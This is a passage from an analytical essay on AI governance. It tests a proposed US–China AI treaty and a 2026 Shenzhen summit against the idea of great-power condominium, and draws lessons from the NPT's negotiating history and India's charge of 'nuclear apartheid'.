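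| A standing right to decide? | Yes, in the Charter | None in any published agreement | Yes, through permanent control of the governing council unless its members share it |

The US–China record is therefore not a condominium. Bull's great powers use restraint, talks and warnings to manage their relations with each other. The fourth answer is less secure than it looks in the table, because Bessent's talk of leadership and Xi's talk of international approval both hint at a right to act for others. Bull distrusted such language. In a late lecture that Hoffmann quotes, he wrote that states are "rightly suspected when they purport to act on behalf of the international community".

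The draft treaty meets all four tests. Its defenders could reply that the danger justifies this, that any state may join, and that they expect the council to grow. The first reply may be right, but it is an argument for having a condominium. The other two would change the verdict only if they changed the answers in the table. For instance, if members outside the council had to approve any tightening of the limits, states that joined would no longer be signing up to whatever Washington and Beijing later decided. An expiry date would weaken the claim to a standing right.

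The provisions on force would still be a problem, because they stretch self-defence to cover a danger that may be years away. Simpson suggests that strongly preventive versions of self-defence could be seen as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony. If only a few states have the means to act on such a doctrine, a rule that formally applies to every state works in practice as a privilege for those few. A country that refused to sign the treaty would not have recognised this privilege, so for that country the hegemony would not even be legalised in Simpson's sense.

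### The three-way meeting in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi held a bilateral meeting in Shenzhen and also met there with Vladimir Putin. It was the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders. Their statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The three countries committed to reforming the UN, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum products "for the benefit of all nations", and warned the International Criminal Court and similar bodies not to abuse their jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

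The declaration Trump and Xi issued with Putin does not mention AI, so the meeting created no three-power arrangement on AI, whatever Trump and Xi agreed that day about human control of military AI.

By the four questions, most of the declaration is ordinary management or only a statement of intention. The point about the International Criminal Court, which issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023, comes closest to condominium. More than 120 other states set up the court, and none of the three countries is a member, yet together they told it how to behave. They announced no means of enforcing their demands. On UN reform, the three leaders claimed special standing by speaking explicitly as permanent members of the Security Council. But they cannot amend the Charter alone, because an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the UN's members and all five permanent members, including France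 and Britain.

### Arguments over a new Yalta

Even before the leaders met, commentators were comparing the summit to Yalta, the Crimean resort where Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin discussed the postwar order in February 1945. For many Europeans, Yalta stands for great powers dividing up a continent without asking the people who live there. In Moscow, the comparison was meant as praise. Beniamino Irdi's *What the Yalta Comparison Really Reveals About Shenzhen* (2026), republished by the German Marshall Fund, reports that Pyotr Tolstoy, head of the Russian parliament's foreign affairs committee, called the meeting a "new Yalta".

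Irdi regards the result as symbolism without substance, but considers the three leaders' ideological alignment historic. The declaration promises UN reform without specifics, fuel without volumes or deadlines, and a nuclear dialogue without a clear path forward. It does not mention Ukraine. AFP's *Xi-Putin-Trump summit* (2026) reports that analysts also found the meeting light on substance but immensely symbolic.

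Wählisch and Wolff (2026), in *Shenzhen summit shows the power the US, China and Russia wield*, also reject the label "Yalta 2.0", since the summit did not carve the world into spheres of influence. They explain the meeting largely by what each leader gained from being seen there. Xi could show that China convenes great powers, Trump could avoid looking like a lame duck after losing the midterm elections, and Putin could sit with the other two as an equal after years of Western efforts to isolate him. They also note that France and Britain did not attend.

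Indian commentators worried more about the format. Hindustan Times' *Shenzhen* (2026) asked whether the three had formed a concert or an exclusive cartel, and said the dialogue offered no support for India's bid for a permanent seat on the Security Council. Hindustan Times' *What the Shenzhen trilateral signalled, and what it didn't* (2026) saw the beginnings of a "G3-style arrangement" for managing international order through exclusive consultations, although the three leaders' wider ambitions still differed considerably. In *Three Powers, No Common Ground* (2026), Hasnain, a retired Indian general who is now governor of Bihar, wrote that the lack of a breakthrough may matter less than the fact that the meeting took place.

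Not all the Indian reaction was hostile. Hindustan Times' *The symbolism and the contradictions of the G3* (2026) called some of the decisions good, some bad and some hypocritical, and welcomed the statement on nuclear war even if it was obvious. Before the summit, Bhadrakumar (2026) had called the meeting vital for shaping a multipolar world in *A tricky tripod that can't afford to trip over*. In Turkey, Ünal (2026) asked in *Shenzhen summit* whether the meeting pointed to a new Yalta or a multipolar future.

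The sceptics are right that the text is thin, but a thin text can still become important. The Atlantic Charter, which Roosevelt and Churchill drew up in August 1941, was thin too. As Simpson notes, nobody ever signed it, and it disappointed a British public that had hoped to hear that America was entering the war. Less than five months later, 26 governments endorsed its principles in the declaration that gave the United Nations its name. But those governments chose to sign, and a vague statement by three leaders gains similar authority only if others choose to endorse it.

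On AI, the outsiders' complaint is nearly the opposite of the fear of a new Yalta. Vashistha (2026) objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. After the Washington summit in September, the economist García Herrero (2026) wrote in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither Washington nor Beijing intended to slow down and that "the rest of the world, Europe included, is not part of the conversation". N-2 in the title means everyone except the two leaders in AI. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had endorsed a slower pace of AI development on 16 September, and eight EU countries had backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. García Herrero thinks neither affected the summit.

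These Europeans wanted the two powers to do more managing, and they declined. In Bull's terms, the two powers were neglecting their duties as great powers, as he had accused the superpowers of doing in 1980. A test for condominium does not cover this complaint, because no one is imposing a rule. The excluded states still bear the risk of a race they cannot slow down, and when two governments choose not to limit AI, they in practice make that choice for everyone.

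García Herrero expects the United States and China to handle their own incidents bilaterally and each lead a club of followers, while Brussels regulates products it does not make. She describes Europe's position as rules without leverage. This understates Europe's leverage, since a US–China limit on computing power would need Dutch cooperation over chip-making machines. But the Netherlands could bargain only over an arrangement that needed its help, and neither the incident channel nor a decision by Washington and Beijing to carry on as they are would need it.

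## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty created two classes of state

The United States and the Soviet Union could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons by themselves. They needed states without the weapons to promise not to acquire them, and those states could ask for something in return. The result was the NPT, a two-tier treaty that gives two classes of state different rights and duties. It is the closest precedent for a pact in which great powers ask other states to give up a powerful technology, and its history shows how much the weaker states could get.

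### From the Irish resolution to the vote of 1968

The two classes first appeared in a proposal from Ireland, a small state without nuclear weapons. On 4 December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on preventing the wider spread of these weapons. *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a diplomat's report written the next day, describes the delegation's original draft. Nuclear powers would undertake not to give the weapons away, while other states would undertake not to make or accept them and to facilitate inspection.

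Dhanapala (2010), in *The management of NPT diplomacy*, sees the Irish resolution as the origin of the NPT and thinks it balanced the two sides' interests more evenly than the later drafts did. The difference lay largely in who drafted the texts, since the Irish resolution did not call for the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals either.

In the UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), better known as Resolution 2028 of 19 November 1965, other states called for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. They also wanted the treaty to be a step towards disarmament.

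The bargaining took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. The other members were their allies and eight non-aligned states, including Mexico, Sweden, India, Brazil and Nigeria. Two of the five states that the treaty would privilege, France and the People's Republic of China, had no part in writing it. France refused to take its seat, and China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, had no seat there or at the UN.

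On 24 August 1967 the two chairs presented identical drafts. According to *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a chapter of the UN yearbook, each had a preamble and eight articles. The first two articles, on transferring and acquiring weapons, were unchanged in the final treaty. The article on inspections was blank because the two governments had not agreed on it, and disarmament appeared only in the preamble, as an intention.

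Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland accepted the text without reservation, but many others wanted changes. Mexico asked for the nuclear powers' intentions to move from the preamble into binding articles. Romania wanted them to commit to specific cuts, and never to use nuclear weapons against a state that had renounced them. India insisted that the treaty stop the nuclear powers from making more nuclear weapons. Sweden proposed gradually extending inspections to the nuclear powers' civilian plants, and Italy wanted a fixed term, after which any party could leave.

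Revised drafts in January 1968 added three articles that had no counterpart in the 1967 text, according to the United Nations' *Subject Index to Annex III of the Report of the Conference*. They covered peaceful nuclear explosions, disarmament negotiations and regional nuclear-free zones, and all three owed much to Mexico. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, which draws on declassified American records, describes how American and Soviet negotiators worked to reword the Mexican proposals so that both governments could accept them. The negotiators did this mainly to build support for the treaty.

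The British, who helped write the treaty, seem not to have seen its disarmament and peaceful-use clauses as one half of a grand bargain, though diplomats now often describe them that way. *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers* notes that the negotiators gave little attention to either clause. They worried far more about nuclear sharing in NATO and about inspections.

Italy, West Germany and other American allies in western Europe insisted on limiting the treaty to a 25-year term, the Acronym Institute recounts, because they did not want a permanent obligation if other countries went on to build the bomb. West Germany belonged to neither the committee nor the UN, yet President Lyndon Johnson joked that "the Germans had practically written the Treaty as it stands now", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. West Germany had this influence because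 it mattered to NATO and could have built a bomb of its own.

In the spring of 1968 the draft treaty went to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. More than seventy delegations spoke over nearly five weeks. Mexico pressed for further amendments, which American diplomats tried to prevent but only partly succeeded. As a result, the clause on peaceful use came to cover equipment and materials as well as information, and to mention the needs of developing regions. The resolution's sponsors also softened its support for the treaty, so that it "commends" the text instead of endorsing it, as Finland's representative explained in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1576th Meeting*.

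Sudan's representative explained to the same meeting why a state without nuclear weapons might support a treaty it thought unbalanced. Seven more countries could build a bomb fairly quickly, and another 36 had reactors. Sudan would have preferred limits on the nuclear powers' own production, but concluded that "defective though it may be, there is greater danger in its rejection".

The UN General Assembly approved the resolution on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Its official voting record, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), lists Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia as voting against. France, India, Brazil and Argentina abstained, along with thirteen African states. The government in Taiwan cast the vote in favour recorded for "China".

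More than three-quarters of the UN's members had therefore backed the text, and the vote bound none of them, because each could still decide whether to ratify the treaty. This gave the treaty much more input legitimacy than any US–China understanding on AI has. But the vote is weaker evidence of legitimacy than it looks, because many of those states, like Sudan, were choosing between this treaty and none.

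### What each class may and must do

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides its parties into two classes by date. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify, and no other state can without an amendment. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. South Africa, which built several bombs after the cut-off, destroyed them before joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1991. The date is arbitrary, but it had already passed when the superpowers presented their drafts, so no government could rush to test a bomb to qualify.

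Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state obtain them. It does not stop them from building more for themselves. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from making or receiving nuclear weapons, or seeking help in making them. Both articles also cover nuclear explosive devices meant for peaceful work, such as digging canals.

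Article III requires inspections only in non-nuclear-weapon states, each of which must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Sweden tried and failed to extend this requirement to the nuclear powers, although the United States and Britain voluntarily offered to open some civilian plants. Article III also bars every party from selling nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless inspections cover the material. This rule applies to buyers outside the treaty too, so a country that never signed must still accept inspections of the material if it wants to buy from a party.

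Article IV calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right" of all parties and commits them to "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of technology. Article VI requires each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. This duty falls on "each of the Parties", so Luxembourg is formally as bound to negotiate as the United States. The article sets no deadline and lists no weapons to cut. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the parties must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but if talks stall, each government can blame the others.

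Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council. The United States introduced the clause, and Dhanapala says Egypt, Burma, Brazil and Nigeria helped shape the final wording.

The table sets out what states other than the nuclear powers asked for and how much of it they obtained.

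| Request | Who pressed for it | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament by the nuclear powers | Mexico, Romania, Brazil, India | A duty to negotiate, with no deadline or required result (Article VI) |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | Mexico and developing states | A firmly worded right, with a vaguer duty on others to help (Article IV) |
| Benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | Mexico, Nigeria | A promise of "appropriate measures" at low cost (Article V) |
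| Freedom to form nuclear-free regions | Mexico | A clear statement that the treaty leaves this right intact (Article VII) |
| A limited term | Italy, West Germany | A binding date for a decision, by majority vote (Article X) |
| Inspection of the nuclear powers | Sweden | Nothing in the treaty |
| Guarantees against nuclear attack | Egypt, Romania, Nigeria, India | Nothing in the treaty; a separate Security Council resolution promising help |

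The treaty's wording is weakest on the nuclear powers' own conduct. Romania, for instance, had asked for specific measures to halt production of nuclear weapons and reduce stocks, but the treaty required only negotiations. Later in 1968, a delegate complained in the UN General Assembly's First Committee that the Geneva negotiators had worked quickly only when their purpose was "disarming nations which were already disarmed".

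The limited term was firmer because it did not depend on the nuclear powers' good faith. After 25 years, a conference had to meet, and a majority of the parties would decide how long to extend the treaty. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's governing board, so each nuclear power has a veto. But an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

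### The extension of 1995

After the treaty's first 25 years, Article X allowed the parties to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but not to end it at once. Non-nuclear-weapon states made up nearly all of the more than 170 parties, so they formally controlled the decision.

Some non-nuclear states wanted another fixed term of 25 years, to put pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm, according to NTI's *The NPT Review Process*. The nuclear powers would then have had to ask for another extension when the term ended. This gave the non-nuclear states real leverage, but it was awkward to use because most of them also relied on the treaty to keep their neighbours from arming, and a permanent treaty offered more certainty about that.

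The United States campaigned hard for indefinite extension. South Africa, which had earlier proposed another 25 years, came to support the American position. The Non-Aligned Movement, the main grouping of states outside the Cold War blocs, never agreed on an alternative. Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, learned from interviews with delegations that a majority already favored indefinite extension before the bargaining began. He drafted the extension decision himself and had a small group of conference officers, group leaders and delegations of his choosing draft the two accompanying decisions. Some of the delegations left out resented this.

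The parties never voted on indefinite extension. They could not agree on whether the ballot should be secret, and Dhanapala feared that any count would expose a divided membership. Instead, the decision recorded that a majority supported extension. An earlier version recorded a consensus that this majority existed, but some non-aligned states refused to join that consensus. They could not deny that the majority existed, however, and let the package through.

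The non-nuclear-weapon states received its other contents in return. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* lists these as a stronger review process, a set of principles and objectives for disarmament, and a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The stronger review process meant preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference. The principles and objectives included a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests, talks on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce arsenals. The resolution was a response to Arab complaints that Israel remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

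The extension took legal effect under Article X, with no end date and no conditions, while the promises made in exchange were political commitments. Breaking those promises does not reopen the extension. Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the nuclear powers' record on disarmament has divided review conferences ever since. A dissatisfied state can still block consensus at those conferences or leave the treaty, but it can no longer propose renewing the treaty for only a few years while it waits to see how the nuclear powers act.

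### A dividing line for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them stress that AI is mostly software with civilian uses, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about its risks. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it can reveal which nuclear policies would fail if applied to AI.

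The cut-off date is hard to copy because AI has no single event as clear as a nuclear test before 1967. Negotiators would have to choose one, and their choice would in effect decide which countries got special status. If they gave it to any country whose developers had trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by a certain date, the United Arab Emirates would qualify, because an institute in Abu Dhabi used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Falcon 180B, a language model it released in 2023. A higher threshold might leave only the United States and China.

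A treaty could instead admit any state that reached the threshold to the privileged class. That would look fairer, but it would give governments a reason to race towards the threshold, which the NPT avoided by setting a cutoff date.

A computing limit on other states would become less effective over time, because developers need less computing each year to reach the same capability. The limit would have to keep falling, and under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, Washington and Beijing would lower it. Other states would therefore be accepting limits not yet written when they joined. This makes an AI treaty harder to defend than the NPT, whose members knew fairly precisely what they were giving up. Letting each state ratify every change would restore the NPT's protection, but the old limit might be useless before enough parliaments had approved a new one.

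### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

A country can renounce nuclear weapons and still run nuclear power stations. Military and civilian uses of AI are much harder to separate, because one training run may produce a model that helps design both medicines and pathogens. A state that gave up frontier training would therefore lose civilian benefits as well as weapons.

The part of the NPT most like a great-power AI agreement is its clause on peaceful nuclear explosions. In the 1960s several governments hoped to use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, but a device that can dig a harbour can also be used as a bomb. Brazil and India wanted every state to be free to develop its own. The treaty instead banned states without nuclear weapons from doing so, and Article V promised them the benefits as a service, at a price that excluded research and development costs. Sudan defended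 the ban, arguing that a country with such devices could withdraw from the treaty and turn them into weapons.

A state that accepted a ban on frontier training would probably get a similar offer of benefit sharing, meaning access to AI's gains, such as the use of other countries' models, in place of the right to build its own. Article V is a poor guide to whether suppliers would honour that offer, because peaceful explosions proved impractical and nobody found out how the nuclear powers would have treated a customer they disliked. Demand for AI, by contrast, is certain, and a supplier can cut off a model far more easily than it can recall a power station. The National Security Archive's *The Mexican Amendments*, a declassified American cable, contains a safeguard that Mexico proposed for Article V, under which nobody could withhold assistance "because of extraneous considerations". The final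 treaty lacks those words, and a middle power negotiating over AI would have good reason to ask for them.

Checking compliance would also be harder. Inspectors can count chips, as they can weigh uranium, but chips are harder to find because they are not radioactive. Hatz also notes that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Mauricio Baker, a researcher whose work is included in the review, is more hopeful and argues that the difficulties may be manageable if inspectors concentrate on hardware. Weaker inspection would affect the treaty's legitimacy as well as its enforcement. Non-nuclear-weapon states got inspection of their neighbours' plants as part of the return for their promise, so an AI treaty with weaker inspection would be a worse deal for the states it restricts.

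### Limits on the leaders

Unlike the NPT, an AI treaty could limit the leading countries from the start, and this is the difference that most helps the case for one. The NPT does not cap the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. The draft superintelligence treaty would stop American and Chinese companies from training above its ceiling as soon as it took effect, so a government asked to accept that ceiling would not have to rely on a promise of future talks.

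That draft therefore divides states differently from the NPT. The NPT gives its parties unequal duties, but it lets a majority of them decide whether to extend the treaty, and no party is bound by an amendment it has not ratified. The AI draft applies the same training limits to all parties but gives only two of them control over those limits. It would be easier to defend if it combined equal limits with the NPT's protections for ordinary members.

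A treaty that copied the NPT more literally would let the leading powers build frontier AI and forbid it to everyone else. The case for it would be weaker than the case for the NPT was in 1968, when each new nuclear power created a fresh risk of war, so stopping the spread was valuable even if existing arsenals stayed. For now, the AI systems most likely to escape human control are the ones the leading powers are building. Banning other states from building frontier AI would still reduce misuse and might remove some pressure to race, but it would leave the largest danger in place. One alternative in Hatz's review, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call "NPT+", would permit a limited spread of advanced AI, with norms for its use and a share of the benefits.

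Excluded states would also have less to bargain with under an AI agreement. The NPT could not enter into force until the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it, so even small countries' signatures had some value. An AI pact enforced through chip supplies would need only the few governments that host the chip industry, so it could work without a country such as Sudan.

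Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They contrast the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. By that reasoning, a US–China treaty has better prospects than a chip club that excludes China. But the argument explains why great powers agree with each other, and a rule that suits both of them may still be bad for other states.

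A limited term would give states other than the AI leaders some of the leverage they lack. For example, an AI treaty could lapse after five years unless a majority of its parties renewed it. Five years would suit a fast-changing technology better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25. The leaders would then have to show regularly that they had kept their own promises. The parties would face the same difficulty as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's parties did in 1995, since refusing to renew would expose them to the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. But with short renewals, they would not have to settle the question permanently.

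## The charge of nuclear apartheid and the replies to it

India never joined the NPT, and its officials have been among the treaty's most persistent critics. They argued from the first drafts that it was discriminatory because it divided states into two classes. Thirty years later the Indian politician Jaswant Singh made the complaint famous as "nuclear apartheid", after the system of racial rule that South Africa kept until the early 1990s. The comparison is unfair in several ways, but the objections behind it are serious, and a few powerful states that restricted AI for everyone else by treaty would have to answer some of them too.

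### India's case in Geneva

V. C. Trivedi represented India on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, where the superpowers presented their identical drafts in August 1967. He replied at length five weeks later, as recorded in the Conference of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). One of his main objections concerned the meaning of "proliferation", which he took to include both the transfer of weapons between countries and the manufacture of new ones. By that definition, the United States was proliferating whenever it added to its own arsenal, and a treaty that stopped only newcomers addressed a consequence but not the cause.

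Other governments had already taken up this point. In a 1966 debate at the UN General Assembly, another country's delegate repeated India's argument that non-proliferation should mean preventing the rapid increase of nuclear weapons. The delegate was also pleased that Canada and India had renounced making such weapons "for all time", but India exploded its first nuclear device eight years later.

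Trivedi based much of his case on the nuclear powers' own statements. British and French representatives had once argued that other countries would build the bomb unless the existing nuclear powers stopped production. Until recently the United States had wanted to stop making nuclear material for weapons as a first step in disarmament. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that no stage of disarmament should give any state a military advantage. Trivedi said the new draft instead gave a "tacit licence to a small group of States" to enlarge their arsenals. He saw no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other".

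Defenders of the draft told India to be realistic, since the nuclear powers would never accept limits on their own production. Trivedi answered that "realism should be a criterion to be applied to all States". He thought it just as unrealistic to expect unaligned countries living under a nuclear threat to be enthusiastic about a treaty that let the threat grow. He was right about the nuclear powers but mostly wrong about the unaligned countries, nearly all of which eventually joined the treaty.

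India also worried about China in particular, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962, was by now a nuclear power, and under the draft could build as many bombs as it liked. Some delegations suggested that the superpowers could guarantee the security of states without nuclear weapons, but Trivedi replied that a guarantee was not the same as security and that the danger came from the arsenals themselves.

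Trivedi also noticed that the draft barred nuclear powers from helping a non-nuclear state build a bomb, but not from helping each other. He suggested that this might be an oversight. The final treaty kept the wording, and the United States has continued to help Britain with its nuclear forces.

### Jaswant Singh and the tests of 1998

India carried out five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. Singh (1998), then senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended them in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that India had kept its nuclear option open without building an arsenal while the world treated nuclear weapons as temporary. In his view, the NPT's members gave the five arsenals permanent approval when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and India could no longer risk holding back. Singh added that China had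 helped Pakistan's nuclear programme, in breach of the treaty, without being penalised.

Singh applied the word "apartheid" to more than the treaty's division of states into two classes. He described a zone of protection running "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", whose members either had nuclear weapons or were protected by an ally that did. Japan, South Korea and Australia also had American protection, and China had its own weapons. By his account, only Africa and southern Asia lacked such protection, and he called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". On this view, West Germany and Italy had given up much less by signing than India would have, because American weapons protected them.

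One of Singh's legal arguments is weaker. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it. Singh said this violated the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. But the clause does not require India to ratify. If anything, it lets India keep the treaty from entering into force for anyone, though it also guaranteed that other governments would press India to sign.

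The larger difficulty is with the remedy, because any government could use Singh's argument for an Indian bomb. If nuclear deterrence worked for the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" Pakistan tested its own bombs fifteen days after India's last test. India had also spent decades calling for a world without nuclear weapons and was now asking to join the nuclear powers. An Indian critic of the tests, writing in Himal Southasian, rejected the claim that India was fighting nuclear apartheid with an "anti-imperialist" bomb. The critic argued that India's relations with China had improved over the previous decade and that India's own doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent".

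Status mattered as well as security. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes India's tests partly to a widespread public desire for international recognition, and adds that another Indian government might well have tested sooner or later. This suggests that a rule that gives a few countries special status makes what it forbids more attractive to the others. It doesn't refute the charge of discrimination, since people who resent an inferior status may have good reason to.

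### What the comparison gets wrong

Singh's article contains little about race, though the word apartheid brings it to mind. The historian Shane Maddock addressed race in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), a history of American policy from the discovery of fission to the presidency of George W. Bush. According to the publisher's summary on OverDrive, Maddock argues that American exceptionalism, an irrational faith in technology, and racial and gender stereotypes led the United States to see itself as the most legitimate nuclear power. Maddock's remedy is the opposite of Singh's. Sirvent (2018), in *BAR Book Forum*, quotes him as saying that the surest way to reduce the risk of nuclear war is to eliminate the weapons.

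The charge also has a colonial history. France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in 1960, while Algerians were fighting for independence. The United States tested bombs in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under a UN trusteeship. Many of the people affected by the tests had no vote in the countries that carried them out, and some of the states they later formed joined the treaty in its lower class.

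Prejudice may have shaped who American officials trusted, but the treaty does not divide states by race. China has the privileged status of a nuclear-weapon state, while Canada, Sweden, Italy, West Germany and South Africa itself joined as non-nuclear-weapon states.

The comparison also misleads about consent. Black South Africans did not choose apartheid and could not leave it, whereas states choose to join the NPT and may withdraw. Apartheid denied people votes, homes, schools and freedom of movement, which are good for anyone to have, while the NPT denies governments a weapon that endangers their neighbours and perhaps their own citizens. But both impose a classification that those at the bottom cannot escape, whatever they do. India cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, however responsibly it behaves, because the treaty reserves that status for states that tested a bomb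 before 1967.

People have also used the phrase for different grievances. Three months before India's tests, The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* applied it to American sanctions on Pakistan. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA later applied it to an international fuel bank, which he feared would become a reason to stop countries from making their own reactor fuel. A phrase with such varied uses doesn't help much in deciding whether a treaty is unjust, so it is better to look at the reasoning behind the charge.

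### The argument without the slogan

The Indian texts suggest an argument with five premises:

1. All states have an equal claim to security and to the means of defending themselves.
2. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other party.
3. A rule that treats states unequally needs a justification that the disfavoured states could accept.
4. The inequality was supposed to be temporary, but the five have kept their weapons and the treaty no longer has an end date.
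5. States that benefit from the rule wrote it, and each of the five can veto an amendment.

Those who make the charge of nuclear apartheid conclude that the disfavoured states have no obligation to respect the division. The charge combines three complaints: that unequal rights are wrong in themselves, that the nuclear powers broke a promise to end the inequality, and that they drew the line to suit themselves. A government can make any one of these complaints without the others. Egypt, for example, accepted unequal rights when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, and has since complained about broken promises.

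The complaint about unequal rights has the least force, because equality alone does not determine whether states should have nuclear weapons. States would be equal if none of them had nuclear weapons, and also if all of them did. Singh said India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for everyone, but for most countries the second would be far worse than the NPT, because each new arsenal gives a state's neighbours another thing to fear.

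The best reply, which builds on this, is that non-nuclear states get security from each other's restraint. Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and both joined the treaty in the 1990s. Argentina gave up an option it might never have used, and Brazil gave up the same option in return. Both benefited from this exchange whether or not the United States disarmed. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states, a real fear in 1968.

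The reply works much less well for India, because restraint is a good bargain only if the neighbours who matter are restrained too. The treaty allowed China its weapons, and Pakistan, India's other nuclear-armed neighbour, never signed. Egypt has a similar problem with Israel, which most governments believe has a nuclear arsenal.

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, offered a more general defence in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). He thought unequal possession could be justified, but only under certain conditions. His book proposes five maxims for nuclear-armed states: treat self-defence as a just but limited cause, never treat nuclear weapons as normal, minimise harm to innocent people, reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term, and rely less on nuclear weapons over time. A state that used its arsenal to bully others, or planned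 to keep it forever, would violate these maxims.

Nye's approach is more persuasive than a flat defence of the five nuclear-weapon states, but it concedes that unequal possession is acceptable only under certain conditions. States without the weapons are therefore entitled to ask whether the five have met those conditions. The last maxim leads to the second complaint.

### The promise and the line

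Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) treats the broken promise as the central issue. She argues that non-nuclear states accepted the NPT as a way to reach a disarmed world, but that it became a way to manage the existing world for the benefit of the nuclear powers. In her view, a temporary inequality can be legitimate even if its end is distant, but it must have an end. She also points out that the treaty's institutions are lopsided, since the IAEA checks whether states without weapons are acquiring them and the Security Council can punish those that do, but no body monitors disarmament. Doyle (2013) makes a related charge, that the United States, Britain and France have concentrated on preventing the spread of weapons at the expense of disarmament, even though liberal democracies might be expected to care about fairness.

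The nuclear powers answer that American and Russian arsenals are far smaller than they were in the Cold War, and that they cannot disarm while countries such as Iran and North Korea break the rules. A more legalistic answer is that the treaty promised only negotiations and set no date. Trivedi had called the wording a platitude before anyone signed it, so the complaint about a broken promise belongs less to India than to the states that took the promise seriously. Tannenwald quotes an Egyptian ambassador who said that Middle Eastern countries felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". Those countries could still decide to stay in the treaty because it restrains their neighbours, but that would not mean they had been treated fairly.

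Defenders of the treaty can answer the third complaint, about who drew the line, by pointing to how many countries have accepted it. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that more than 190 countries have joined and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Whatever the drafters' motives, nearly every government later considered their terms and accepted them. It is hard to think of another rule that divides states so openly and has such wide agreement.

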